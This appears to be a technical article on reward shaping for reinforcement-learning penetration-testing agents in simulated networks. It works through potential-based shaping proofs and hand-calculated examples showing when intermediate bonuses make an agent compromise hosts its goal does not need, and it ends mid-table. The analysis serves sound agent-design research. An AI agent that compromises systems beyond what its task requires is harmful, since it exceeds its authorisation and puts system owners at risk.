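# Potential-based reward shaping and unneeded host compromise in penetration-testing agents

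## How attack agents are rewarded, and which compromises the goal does not need

Penetration testing is the practice of attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Skilled testers are scarce, and researchers have tried to automate part of the job with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favor actions that bring more reward. The agents train on simulated networks. Their designers often add rewards for intermediate successes, such as finding a new machine or breaking into one, because an agent that receives no reward until the very end may learn slowly or not at all. However, these added rewards can give the agent an incentive to break into machines it does not need to compromise to reach its goal.

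Whether a compromise is unneeded depends on the goal of the test. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards institute NIST, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers set their goals and rules during planning. They then alternate between discovery and attack, because compromising one machine can let them reach others that outsiders normally cannot. The guide warns that a test can damage systems or put them out of action, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it, which is a reason to leave unneeded machines alone. But it also recommends testing several systems to learn how far an intruder could get, so clients sometimes want testers to compromise many machines.

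### The simulated network

*Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) introduced the Network Attack Simulator (NASim), which many later simulators extend. NASim models a network as hosts, or machines, grouped into subnets. Hosts in the same subnet can all communicate with one another, and firewalls control which traffic passes between subnets. The agent can scan a host to learn what software it runs, or try to take control of the host with an exploit, which targets vulnerable software and may fail with a fixed probability. At first the agent can reach only the hosts exposed to the outside world. Compromising a host lets the agent reach the rest of that subnet and the subnets next to it.

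*Understanding Scenarios*, part of NASim's documentation, describes a small network of five hosts in three subnets: a server that faces the internet, a server in a sensitive subnet, and three user machines. The agent's aim is to get root access (full control) on the sensitive server and on one particular user machine, each worth 1,000. Exploits cost between 1 and 3. Some give only "user" access, and the agent then needs a separate privilege escalation action to get root. The internet-facing server is not a target, but the agent has to go through it because nothing else connects to the outside.

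Simulators are used mainly for their speed, but they are less realistic than real systems. Schwartz measured about 17,000 actions per second on a simulated network of 480 machines, compared with roughly four scans per second between two virtual machines running real software. In *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) present a successor with up to 80 times the throughput of earlier simulators, and they deliberately leave out detection and any response by defenders. A needless break-in in such a simulator cannot crash a hospital database. The only consequences for the agent are some delay and whatever penalty the designer assigned to the action.

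### Return, discounting and the optimal policy

Mathematically, the simulator is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (which hosts the agent controls, which it can reach, and so on), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the discounted sum of all the rewards in it:

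G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a reward loses for each step of delay. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. (Expected, because exploits can fail and networks can vary.)

In Schwartz's experiments, every action has a reward of −1, each sensitive host adds 10, and γ is 0.99. In a network with one gateway, one target behind it, and exploits that always work, an agent that takes the gateway and then the target gets −1 on the first step and 10 − 1 = 9 on the second, for a return of −1 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.91. If it first breaks into a third host that leads nowhere, the return is −1 − 0.99 + 0.9801 × 9 = 6.83. The optimal policy therefore skips the third host. Compromising it lowers the return by a little over 1, mostly because of the extra exploit and partly because the reward for the target arrives later.

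### Why designers add rewards along the way

A reward can define the optimal policy and still not help an agent learn it if the agent never reaches the target. Researchers call a reward sparse when most episodes contain nothing positive. *AlphaCNOT* (2026), a paper on finding short quantum circuits, explains that when only a complete solution is rewarded, an untrained model solves none of its first episodes, so the reward is constant and the model can't learn from it. Networks are prone to this problem because the number of possible states grows quickly with their size. Schwartz's test networks had 16 hosts and five exploitable services, and the agent could know that a service was present on a host, know that it was absent, or not know either way. That alone allows 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁸.

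Agents can still sometimes learn from sparse rewards. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned to turn crystals to a target orientation. With a constant penalty per step and a reward of 100 at the end, it learned more slowly than with detailed feedback but reached the same level of performance. The same may be true of penetration testing on small networks. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) ran an agent that acted at random on networks of five to eight hosts. They set a limit of 5,000 steps, which was ten times that agent's average episode length, rounded up. The random agent therefore finished the task in about 500 steps or fewer on average, while their best trained agents needed 15 to 20. On networks this small, intermediate rewards may do more to shorten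 training than to make learning possible. Random actions are much less likely to succeed on larger networks.

There is also some evidence that detailed rewards do harm. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to defend simulated networks of 2 to 50 nodes under several reward schemes, with 25 training runs for each experiment. On average, the best defenders came from a sparse scheme that gave +1 when no node was compromised and −1 when all were. Schemes that penalised every compromised node, and in one case actions too, did worse and gave less consistent training. Bates and colleagues add that the agent must encounter the sparse reward often for this to hold. A defender that starts with a clean network can collect it almost at once. An attacker is rewarded only after a chain of successful actions, so the result does not transfer easily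 to attack agents, which helps explain why their designers keep adding rewards.

### Task reward and shaping reward

The task reward defines what the agent is meant to achieve, and a shaping reward is added to it to speed up learning. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) writes the sum as R′ = R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping reward, and warns that a policy that is optimal for R′ may be suboptimal for R. *ARMS* (2026), on training several agents at once, also counts replacing R outright as shaping, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) remarks that some of the literature applies the term to any change in the reward. The narrower sense, in which F is added and R stays in place, is more useful here because, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it leaves the original reward available as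 the standard for judging the agent.

Work on attack agents often doesn't define R separately from the reward used in training. Schwartz uses a single formula, the value of newly compromised machines minus the cost of the action, both to state the goal and to train the agent. That is harmless as long as only the goal machines have value, and Schwartz's example of an ordinary machine has a value of zero. The goal becomes ambiguous when ordinary machines have value too. In their 2025 work on small networks, Simon and colleagues describe the goal as root access on two sensitive hosts, worth 100 each, but the reward also includes 5 for any other host. They present the 5 as a modest reward for gaining access, in a hierarchy that mirrors how real attackers rank their targets. This suggests that compromising other hosts is part of the task, though their statement of the goal suggests that the 5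 is only encouragement along the way.

The ambiguity also affects evaluation. If researchers score a trained agent by its total reward, every reward of 5 it collected counts as success, and a policy that detours through side machines can score higher than one that goes directly to the target. Bates and colleagues make the same criticism of simulators for defenders, which usually evaluate an agent with the same hand-made reward used to train it. They instead measured the largest number of compromised nodes at any point within a step, which does not depend on the training reward.

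The most defensible way to separate task reward from shaping is to take the stated goal literally. The task reward is then the reward for the goal hosts minus the penalties for actions, and any other reward is shaping, whatever its designers call it. This is a choice, and someone who wants every host tested should instead count the rewards of 5 as part of the task. For that person, most of the compromises at issue are needed.

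### What makes a compromise goal-irrelevant

With the task reward fixed, "unneeded" can have an exact meaning. A compromise of a host is goal-irrelevant if the agent could have reached the goal without it at no lower task return. Consider the moment just before the agent attacks some host h. Let V(with h) be the highest expected task return among policies that attack h next, and V(without h) the highest among policies that never take over h. The compromise is goal-irrelevant when

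V(without h) ≥ V(with h).

Shaping rewards stay out of both quantities. Otherwise a large enough bonus would make any host relevant by decree.

When the two returns are equal, the label applies only if the policy without h also takes over fewer hosts. Otherwise, if two gateways led to the target equally well, compromising either one would be labeled irrelevant, which would be odd because the agent needs one of them.

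The gateway in the earlier example is a pivot host, one that the agent must compromise to reach the goal. Attacking it allows a return of 7.91. Without it, the agent can never collect the reward of 10, and its best option is to give up at once for a return of 0 (assuming that giving up carries no penalty). The compromise is therefore relevant, even though the gateway itself carries no reward. The third host is a side host, which the agent can compromise but which does not help it reach the goal. V(with h) is 6.83 and V(without h) is 7.91, so compromising this host is goal-irrelevant.

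Suppose the target is behind one of two gateways, A or B, with equal probability, and the agent has to control a gateway to see what is behind it. The agent takes A, finds nothing, takes B, and then takes the target, for a return of 6.83. In hindsight, A looks like a side host, since going directly to B would have returned 7.91. But the agent couldn't have known that before the attack, when the plan of trying A and then B if A was empty had an expected return of 7.37. A plan that ruled out A had an expected return of 3.46, because half the time the agent would have taken B, found nothing and given up. The compromise of A was therefore relevant, given what the agent knew at the time.

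The verdict also moves with the odds. If the chance that the target lies behind A falls below about 11 per cent, never touching A has a higher expected return than starting there, and a first move against A becomes goal-irrelevant. Give the agent a plan of the network that shows the target behind B, and A is a plain side host from the start. (All of these figures are arithmetic on assumed costs, not results from trained agents.)

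This situation is called partial observability. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the network has a definite state, but the agent receives only observations of it and must act on its belief, which assigns a probability to each state the network might be in. The two values in the definition must therefore be computed from this belief rather than the true state. The case of the two gateways is plausible. In the simulator that Simon and colleagues built for the 2025 study, an agent needs root access on a machine in a subnet to scan that subnet for further hosts, so compromising a machine is sometimes the only way to find others.

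What an agent "knew at the time" includes whatever it learned in earlier episodes. If the network never changes, the agent can memorize the layout. Simon and colleagues tested this by training an agent on four fixed networks. It averaged a reward of about 195 on those four and failed badly on 100 new ones. Such an agent might have had good reason to look behind A in its first episode, but it has none after thousands of episodes on the same network. Their own simulator generates a new network for every episode, so the agent can't know the layout in advance. They note that most earlier work let the agent see the whole state. In that setting, the need for information never justifies a break-in, because there is no uncertainty to resolve.

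In Schwartz's test networks, each with 16 machines, an agent has to exploit as few as three to reach both sensitive ones. Under the task reward alone, the agent loses a little reward for each unneeded machine it exploits among the other thirteen. A bonus for taking over machines can turn that loss into a gain, even if the bonus is given only once per machine. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) observes that a one-time milestone bonus stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly but can still change which course of action earns the most reward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one family of added rewards, built from differences in a "potential" assigned to each state, does not change the optimal policy. This raises the questions of which rewards in published simulators make goal-irrelevant compromises optimal, and whether designers could have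 given the same encouragement in potential-based form without that effect.

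## The theorem on potential-based shaping and its conditions

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. Part of each lap took it closer to the goal and earned a reward, and the rest brought no penalty, so it could keep collecting rewards without reaching the goal.

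Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of positions. Each move earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the end of the row earns 100. If each move toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can repeat this until it has collected more than the goal is worth. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes this, because going forward and back then earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

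### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, however the states connect and whatever the task rewards are. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.)

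The proof takes little more than addition. Follow one run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, and the sum collapses like a telescope to

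γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In a run that never ends, the first term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a run that ends, the designer can remove the term by setting the final potential to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has not yet acted in s₀, so its actions cannot change this amount. Exploits can fail, so one policy can produce many different runs, but the cancellation happens in each run and therefore also in their average. Every policy loses the same amount, so whichever was best before is still best.

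Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the path. The comparison is inexact under discounting, because a lap of n steps that starts and ends in state s adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is not quite zero. If the potential is negative, such as minus the distance to the goal, the lap adds a small positive shaping reward. For example, a two-step lap adds 1.99 when γ is 0.99 and the potential is −100. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains, the agent still gains nothing overall by circling. Its shaping rewards come to 100 over the whole run whether it circles or goes straight to the goal, and circling only changes when it receives them.

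The γ in the formula matters for the same reason, and it must be the agent's own discount factor. If a designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the potentials no longer cancel completely. The agent keeps about (1 − γ)Φ(s) for every step it spends in a state s along the way, so it can collect a small reward for staying there without making progress. At γ = 0.99, a state with a potential of 100 would bring about 1 per step, which is enough to offset the deduction for one action in Schwartz's simulator.

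### The ranking of all policies

The cancellation did not depend on the policy being optimal. For every policy π,

shaped return of π = task return of π − Φ(s₀).

Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the ranking of policies from a given start and the differences between their returns. In the earlier network with one gateway, one target and one side host, the direct attack had a return of 7.91 and the detour through the side host had 6.83. Any potential that is zero at the end of the episode lowers both returns by Φ(s₀), so the difference remains 1.08. If the starting state is random, expected returns fall by the average of Φ(s₀) instead, and the ranking still holds.

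Shaping also preserves the ranking of actions within each state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same number from every action available in s. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal, which matters because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum. For this reason, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies. If a change to the reward protected only the best policy, the second-best could be one that breaks into a dozen unneeded hosts, and training might well end there.

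The identity also implies that an ideal potential Φ(s) would equal the highest task return obtainable from s. The best shaped return from every state would then be zero, and the agent could recognize a good action from the reward on the next step. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) points out that nobody can compute this potential without already knowing the environment, so designers have to approximate it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that a fixed potential has the same effect on certain learners as using its values as their initial Q-values.

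Ng and colleagues proposed potentials based on distance and on subgoals. In one of their test problems, which Klassen describes, an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to a final square. One potential they tried is the negative of the estimated remaining effort, so it rises as the agent collects flags. On a network, the natural counterparts of the flags are pivot hosts. A side host would not be a flag, so the designer of such a potential has to know or guess which hosts lie on the way to the goal.

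### What it means that the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, then in some decision process it makes the wrong policy optimal. That process need not be the one the designer is using, so the result does not show, as people sometimes think, that every other bonus corrupts the agent. Without further assumptions about the decision process, though, the designer cannot rule out that the bonus changes the optimal policy.

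The proof constructs such a process, which has three states in Lu and colleagues' adaptation of the original argument. From s₁ the agent can go straight to s₃, where rewards stop, or take a detour through s₂. Let Δ be the amount by which the discounted shaping rewards on the detour exceed the shaping reward on the direct route. For a potential-based reward, Δ is zero for every choice of three states (with the potential of s₃ set to zero). If F is not potential-based, some choice gives a nonzero Δ. For that choice, let the task reward be Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under the task reward, but the detour is better by Δ/2 once the designer adds F. If Δ is negative, adding F reverses the preference in the other direction.

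A side host is a detour of this kind, but on a real network the designer can't choose the task reward to make the argument work. The bonus changes the optimum only if it outweighs the reward lost to the detour's extra actions and delay. On a network where every reachable host is a pivot host, a bonus of any size is harmless because there are no detours to take. The converse alone therefore can't show that a published reward design changes the optimum. That requires comparing the sizes of the bonuses with the losses from the detours.

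The original proof of the converse allows any state to lead to any other, as if the designer knew nothing about the environment. That is a strange assumption for a network simulator, where the agent can't own a machine behind a firewall before it owns anything else. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse still holds when the designer knows which transitions are possible, provided there are what they call distinguishing actions, meaning that if a state can lead to two different next states, different actions could lead to each. Potential-based shaping is then still the only added reward that is safe for every task reward and every set of probabilities compatible with the possible transitions.

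Network simulators plausibly meet this requirement. Different exploits take over different hosts, and some action, such as repeating a scan, usually changes nothing. This is an inference from how the simulators work, as Jenner and colleagues do not discuss networks. If it holds, a designer who wants one bonus to be safe on every network a generator might produce, with any costs and any goal, must use a potential. A designer with a single fixed network and a single goal has more freedom.

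### Which changes are safe on one known network

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how much more. Take one decision process with known transition probabilities, a task reward R and a changed reward R′. They proved that R and R′ have the same optimal policies if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

expected value of [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

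with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R. Here Ψ(s) is the best return from s under the changed reward. The condition amounts to saying that every action that was optimal must still attain this best return, and every other action must fall short of it. How far short makes no difference.

Potential-based rewards satisfy this condition, and so do many others. Suppose an exploit succeeds four times in five, and the designer adds a reward of 1 for each success and −4 for each failure. The average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so every policy's expected return on this network is unchanged. No potential could produce this reward, because a failed exploit receives −4 and a repeated scan receives 0, even though both leave the network in the same state. But the average is zero only at that success rate. If the exploit works nine times in ten, each attempt adds an average of 0.5, so the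 same reward encourages break-ins.

The condition is of limited use for designing a bonus, because checking it requires knowing the optimal actions, which the agent is supposed to find. It is more useful for auditing a bonus. On a small network, a researcher can compute the optimal actions with and without the bonus and check whether they match.

Preserving more than the optimum further limits how the designer can change the reward, even on a single known network. Skalse and colleagues considered preferences between gambles over whole runs, such as an even chance of a quick success or a long failure. The designer can preserve all of these preferences only by multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding potential-based shaping in which all starting states have the same potential, altering rewards for transitions the agent can never reach, or combining these changes. Skalse and colleagues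 did not determine exactly which changes preserve the ranking of policies. This is a weaker requirement because a policy can't produce every imaginable gamble.

### The terminal condition

When a run ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) from the proof remains in the shaped return, and designers can easily overlook it. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions that each end the episode. The first gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and leads to a state with a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of zero, so the shaped return is 1,000γ for the first action and 100 + 10γ for the second. The worse action therefore has the higher shaped return whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. Practical discount factors are far higher than that.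 At γ = 0.99, the shaped returns are 990 for the first action and 109.9 for the second.

The remedy is the terminal condition, which requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. The two actions then bring 0 and 100, as they should. The last shaping reward becomes −Φ of the state before the end, which cancels whatever the agent had accumulated on the way, whether positive or negative. Setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, does not help, because the two routes could pass through states with different potentials just before the end, and the agent would keep the difference.

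Grześ also shows that without discounting, the end states can have any potential, not only zero, provided they all have the same one. With discounting, even a shared nonzero potential C leaves a term γᴺC that depends on the length of the run, so a positive C rewards the agent for finishing early, including by giving up.

A bonus of 1 per step shows why the terminal condition matters. In a process that never ends, the bonus does not change which policies are optimal, because it is potential-based. At γ = 0.99, giving every state a potential of −100 produces exactly 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 per step. If the episode can end, the terminal condition requires a final potential of zero, so the last step must bring 100 instead of 1, which equals the discounted value of the bonuses the agent gives up by finishing. A designer who rewards each step with 1 but omits this larger final bonus gives the agent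 a reason to delay reaching the goal.

Attack simulators nearly always have more than one way to end an episode. The agent may reach its targets or run out of steps, and Grześ stresses that a step limit turns whatever state the agent is in into an end state. The same state can therefore end one episode and be an ordinary state in the next, and its potential has to be zero only when it ends the episode. Suppose the potential counts 5 for each compromised host, γ is 0.99, and the agent has one action left with no chance of reaching the target. If the designer ignores the step limit, compromising a side host raises the final potential by 5 and adds 4.95 to the reward on that step. This outweighs a penalty of 1 for the exploit, so the agent would use its last action on a needless break-in. Setting the potential to zero when time runs out removes that gain.

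The error, discounted to the start of the episode, shrinks as the episode gets longer. A final potential keeps 37 per cent of its weight after 100 steps and practically none after 5,000, the limit that Simon and colleagues used. But the incentive has its full strength in the last few steps before the limit, so it could still affect what the agent does there.

The version of the proof in *Reward Shaping* instead keeps the ordinary shaping reward on every step and subtracts the last potential in a separate reward term when time runs out, which gives the same total. In both versions, the agent should be able to see how many steps remain. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to it, one on the last step and one much earlier, would have different shaping rewards.

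### Potentials that change during training

A potential that drops to zero at a deadline depends on time as well as on the state. Potentials also change for another reason: designers rarely know a good one at the outset, and some methods revise it as the agent learns. Researchers once assumed that the potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it doesn't, and tested the result with random potentials that never settled. The shaping reward becomes

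F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. The sum collapses as before, because the amount the agent receives on entering a state is the amount it pays on leaving.

Shaping with a potential that changes over time works only if the program stores the old value. Suppose a state has a potential of 8 when the agent arrives, and the program lowers it to 5 before the agent leaves. Arriving adds 8 to the agent's reward, before discounting, so leaving should subtract 8. If the program uses the current value instead, it subtracts only 5, and the agent keeps the other 3, less the discount. If potentials generally fall as hosts become familiar, every first visit would leave the agent with a similar surplus, and the designer would have accidentally recreated a one-off bonus.

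*A Unified Framework* describes a related problem with reusing stored transitions, as many learning algorithms do. If the potential of the arrival state is updated but the departure state keeps its old potential, the potentials no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential is sound at that moment, but the agent then faces a slightly different shaped reward after each revision. The review also notes that when the potential depends on the learner's own estimates or memory, the theorem's guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the learner and does not automatically carry over to the original task.

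### Potentials over beliefs and histories

Most of the argument so far assumes that the agent can see the state. Under partial observability, the agent's belief replaces the state. A belief contains everything the agent knows that bears on the future, so beliefs form a Markov decision process, and the theorem applies to a potential Φ(b) defined over them. *A Unified Framework* classes this as ordinary fixed shaping on an enlarged state, because the rule that assigns potentials stays fixed as the belief changes. The shaping terms also telescope when the potential depends on the full history of actions and observations.

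Such a potential can reward a break-in that finds nothing, as in the earlier example of two gateways, either of which may hide the target. The odds and costs are the same as before, and the potential of a belief is the best expected task return from that point. It is 7.37 at the start, 9 after the agent takes A and finds the target behind it, and 7.91 after it takes A and finds nothing. The shaping reward for taking A is therefore 0.99 × 9 − 7.37 = 1.54 in the first case and 0.99 × 7.91 − 7.37 = 0.46 in the second. The second reward is positive because the agent has learned where the target is.

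If a side host reveals nothing about the gateways, compromising it leaves the belief about the target unchanged, and the shaping reward is 0.99 × 7.37 − 7.37 = −0.07. Including the cost of the exploit, the agent loses 1.07, whereas it loses nothing on average by taking A. (These figures are again calculated from assumed costs.) A well-chosen potential over beliefs can thus reward a compromise for the information it provides without rewarding compromise itself.

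A belief over whole networks takes a lot of computation, but a simulator stores the true state even when the agent doesn't know it, so a designer could compute the potential from that state instead. The shaping rewards still reduce to −Φ(s₀) in every run that ends at zero potential, and the ranking of policies stays the same, provided the agent does not use the rewards as clues when it chooses actions. If it did, a jump in reward after a scan could reveal where the target was, and the agent would be solving an easier problem than the original one.

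Some agents plan by simulating a limited number of steps from their current belief, and the point where each simulation stops is an end state. Grześ reports that Eck and colleagues had shown shaping to preserve the optimal policy in such planning only as the number of steps grows without limit. Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero at the cutoff preserves the optimal policy for any number of steps. However, planners may have a reason to give up this guarantee and keep the final potential, because it can indicate how promising the situation is where the simulation stops.

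### Games against a defender

A live defender can block the attacker or take machines back. If the defender follows a fixed policy, it is part of the environment and the theorem applies unchanged. If both sides learn, the attacker has no single optimal policy, because its best policy depends on the defender's. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

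Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, and that no other form of added reward does so in every game. Each player can have a different potential, and the players' interests need not be exactly opposed. The result follows from the same cancellation as before. When the defender's policy is fixed, shaping subtracts the attacker's own Φ(s₀) from the return of every attacker policy, so the attacker's best replies do not change. The same holds for the defender. In such a game, an extra foothold may well be worth having because the defender might evict the attacker from the first one, and potential-based shaping neither creates nor removes that reason.

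The terminal condition also applies to games with multiple agents. Grześ illustrates this with a two-round game for two cooperating agents. The first agent can choose a route that leads to a payoff of 9, or one where matching choices yield 10 and mismatched choices yield −10. No equilibrium ends in a mismatch, because the first agent could get 9 instead. A large enough potential on the mismatched end state creates a new equilibrium there.

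Even with the terminal condition in place, shaping can affect what agents learn when a game has several equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko point out that it changes how the agents explore, and so may change which equilibrium they reach. If the attacker takes over three hosts in one equilibrium and ten in another, adding a potential could lead the agents to the second instead of the first without violating the theorem.

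## A small network worked through: when a bonus makes an unneeded compromise optimal

A bonus makes a needless break-in optimal when it outweighs the reward the agent loses by taking the detour. The comparison is simple enough to work out by hand on a network of three hosts.

The network has a pivot host, a side host and a goal host. At first the agent can reach only the pivot. Once it has taken the pivot, it can attack either of the other two. Taking the goal host adds 100 to the reward and ends the episode. Every action succeeds and subtracts 1 from the reward, the agent can see the whole network, and γ is 0.99. The reward has the same form as in Schwartz's simulator, and 100 is also the value of a sensitive host in *GAIL-PT* (2022), a penetration-testing system that learns partly from expert knowledge. All the results below are calculations on this invented network, not results from trained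 agents.

### What the detour costs

The direct plan takes the pivot and then the goal. The detour takes the pivot, the side host and then the goal. Under the task reward alone, their returns are

direct: −1 + 0.99 × 99 = 97.01

detour: −1 − 0.99 + 0.9801 × 99 = 95.04.

The direct plan is better by γ(100 − 99γ) = 1.97, so compromising the side host is goal-irrelevant.

These returns are measured from the start of the episode, but the agent has no choice to make until one step later, when it holds the pivot. Measured from there, the difference is 1.99. Of this, 1 is the penalty for attacking the side host, and 0.99 is the reduction in the goal's net reward of 99, which is discounted by 1 per cent because it comes one step later.

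### The threshold for a one-off bonus

Now suppose the designer adds a one-off bonus b for each host other than the goal. Both plans collect the bonus for the pivot on the first step, so it has no effect on the choice between them. The bonus for the side host does. Let c be the cost of an action and V the value of the goal. An agent that holds the pivot can expect

V − c if it takes the goal at once, or

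b − c + γ(V − c) if it takes the side host first.

The side host is worth taking when b is greater than

b* = c + (1 − γ)(V − c).

Here b* is 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.99, the sum of the attack's penalty and the loss from delay. With a bonus of 1.50, the direct plan is still optimal because the bonus exceeds the penalty but not the sum. With a bonus of 2, the optimal policy includes a compromise that the goal does not need.

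The threshold is low because the goal's value affects it only through the delay. In the earlier network, where the target was worth 10, the threshold is 1.09. Making the goal more valuable raises the threshold slowly. For a bonus of 5 to leave the direct plan optimal, the goal would have to be worth at least 401. Reducing γ raises the threshold faster, to 5.95 at γ = 0.95 with a goal worth 100. But a reward 20 steps away then keeps only 36 per cent of its value, compared with 82 per cent at γ = 0.99, which worsens the problem of faint distant rewards that designers add bonuses to solve.

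### All the side hosts or none

Most networks have more than one side host. Suppose the agent takes N hosts, pivots and side hosts together, before it takes the goal. Each of them brings b − c, so the return is

(b − c)(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) + γᴺ(V − c).

Summing the series and rearranging gives

(b − c)/(1 − γ) + γᴺ × [(V − c) − (b − c)/(1 − γ)].

The agent would collect (b − c)/(1 − γ) if it could take a new host on every step forever. The number of hosts affects the return only through γᴺ, which shrinks as N grows. If the bracket is positive, a smaller N gives a higher return, so the optimal agent takes only the pivots. If the bracket is negative, a larger N gives a higher return, so the optimal agent takes every side host it can reach before it turns to the goal. The bracket changes sign at b*, where every choice is equally good. The threshold is therefore the same for every side host, and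 no other bonus makes it optimal to take some of these hosts and leave others. The threshold also doesn't depend on the number of pivots, as long as they earn the same bonus.

This makes the optimal policy very sensitive to the bonus b near the threshold. In a network with thirteen side hosts, as many unneeded machines as Schwartz's test networks had, the optimal agent compromises none of them when b is 1.98 and all thirteen when b is 2. At b = 2, compromising all thirteen raises the total return the designer trains on, bonuses included, by 0.12 over the direct plan, from 99.01 to 99.13. It lowers the task return, which the designer cares about, by about 24, from 97.01 to 72.88.

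### Exploits that fail or take several actions

If an attack on a side host succeeds only with probability p, each attempt earns an average bonus of pb. Whether or not it works, the attempt subtracts c from the reward and delays the goal by one step. It is worthwhile when pb is greater than c + (1 − γ)(V − c), so the threshold for b becomes b*/p. This is 2.49 for an exploit that works four times in five and 3.98 for one that works half the time. After a failure the agent faces the same choice as before, so if the first attempt was worthwhile, the optimal agent keeps attacking until it succeeds.

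Unreliable exploits therefore protect side hosts somewhat, but they also lead to more attacks on the same machine when the bonus is large enough. If side hosts differ in difficulty, each has its own threshold, and the all-or-none result holds only among hosts that are equally hard to take. With a bonus of 3, the optimal agent would attack a host whose exploit works 80 per cent of the time and ignore one whose exploit works 50 per cent of the time.

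Taking a host may also require several actions, such as a scan followed by an exploit. If the bonus arrives only with the last action, the threshold is about 4.0 for two actions and 6.0 for three, because each extra action adds a cost and a delay. A penalty for compromising a side host would raise the threshold by the same amount. The difficulty of compromising the goal host has little effect on the threshold. If the exploit there works only half the time, the value of going for the goal drops from 99 to 97.03 and the threshold from 1.99 to 1.97.

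### The same bonus as a potential

The designer can offer the same encouragement through a potential. Let Φ be b times the number of non-goal hosts the agent holds, which is zero at the start, b when the agent holds the pivot and 2b when it also holds the side host. The table gives the shaping reward at each step, and the total discounted to the start, for the one-off bonus and for three ways of using this potential. Only the version called "correct" meets all the conditions of the theorem.

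| Added reward | Plan | Taking the pivot | Taking the side host | Taking the goal | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off bonus | direct | b | – | 0 | b |
| One-off bonus | detour | b | b | 0 | 1.99b |
| Correct potential | direct | 0.99b | – | −b | 0 |
| Correct potential | detour | 0.99b | 0.98b | −2b | 0 |
| No terminal condition | direct | 0.99b | – | −0.01b | 0.9801b |
| No terminal condition | detour | 0.99b | 0.98b | −0.02b | 1.9406b |
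| No γ, with payback at the end | direct | b | – | −b | 0.01b |
| No γ, with payback at the end | detour | b | b | −2b | 0.0298b |

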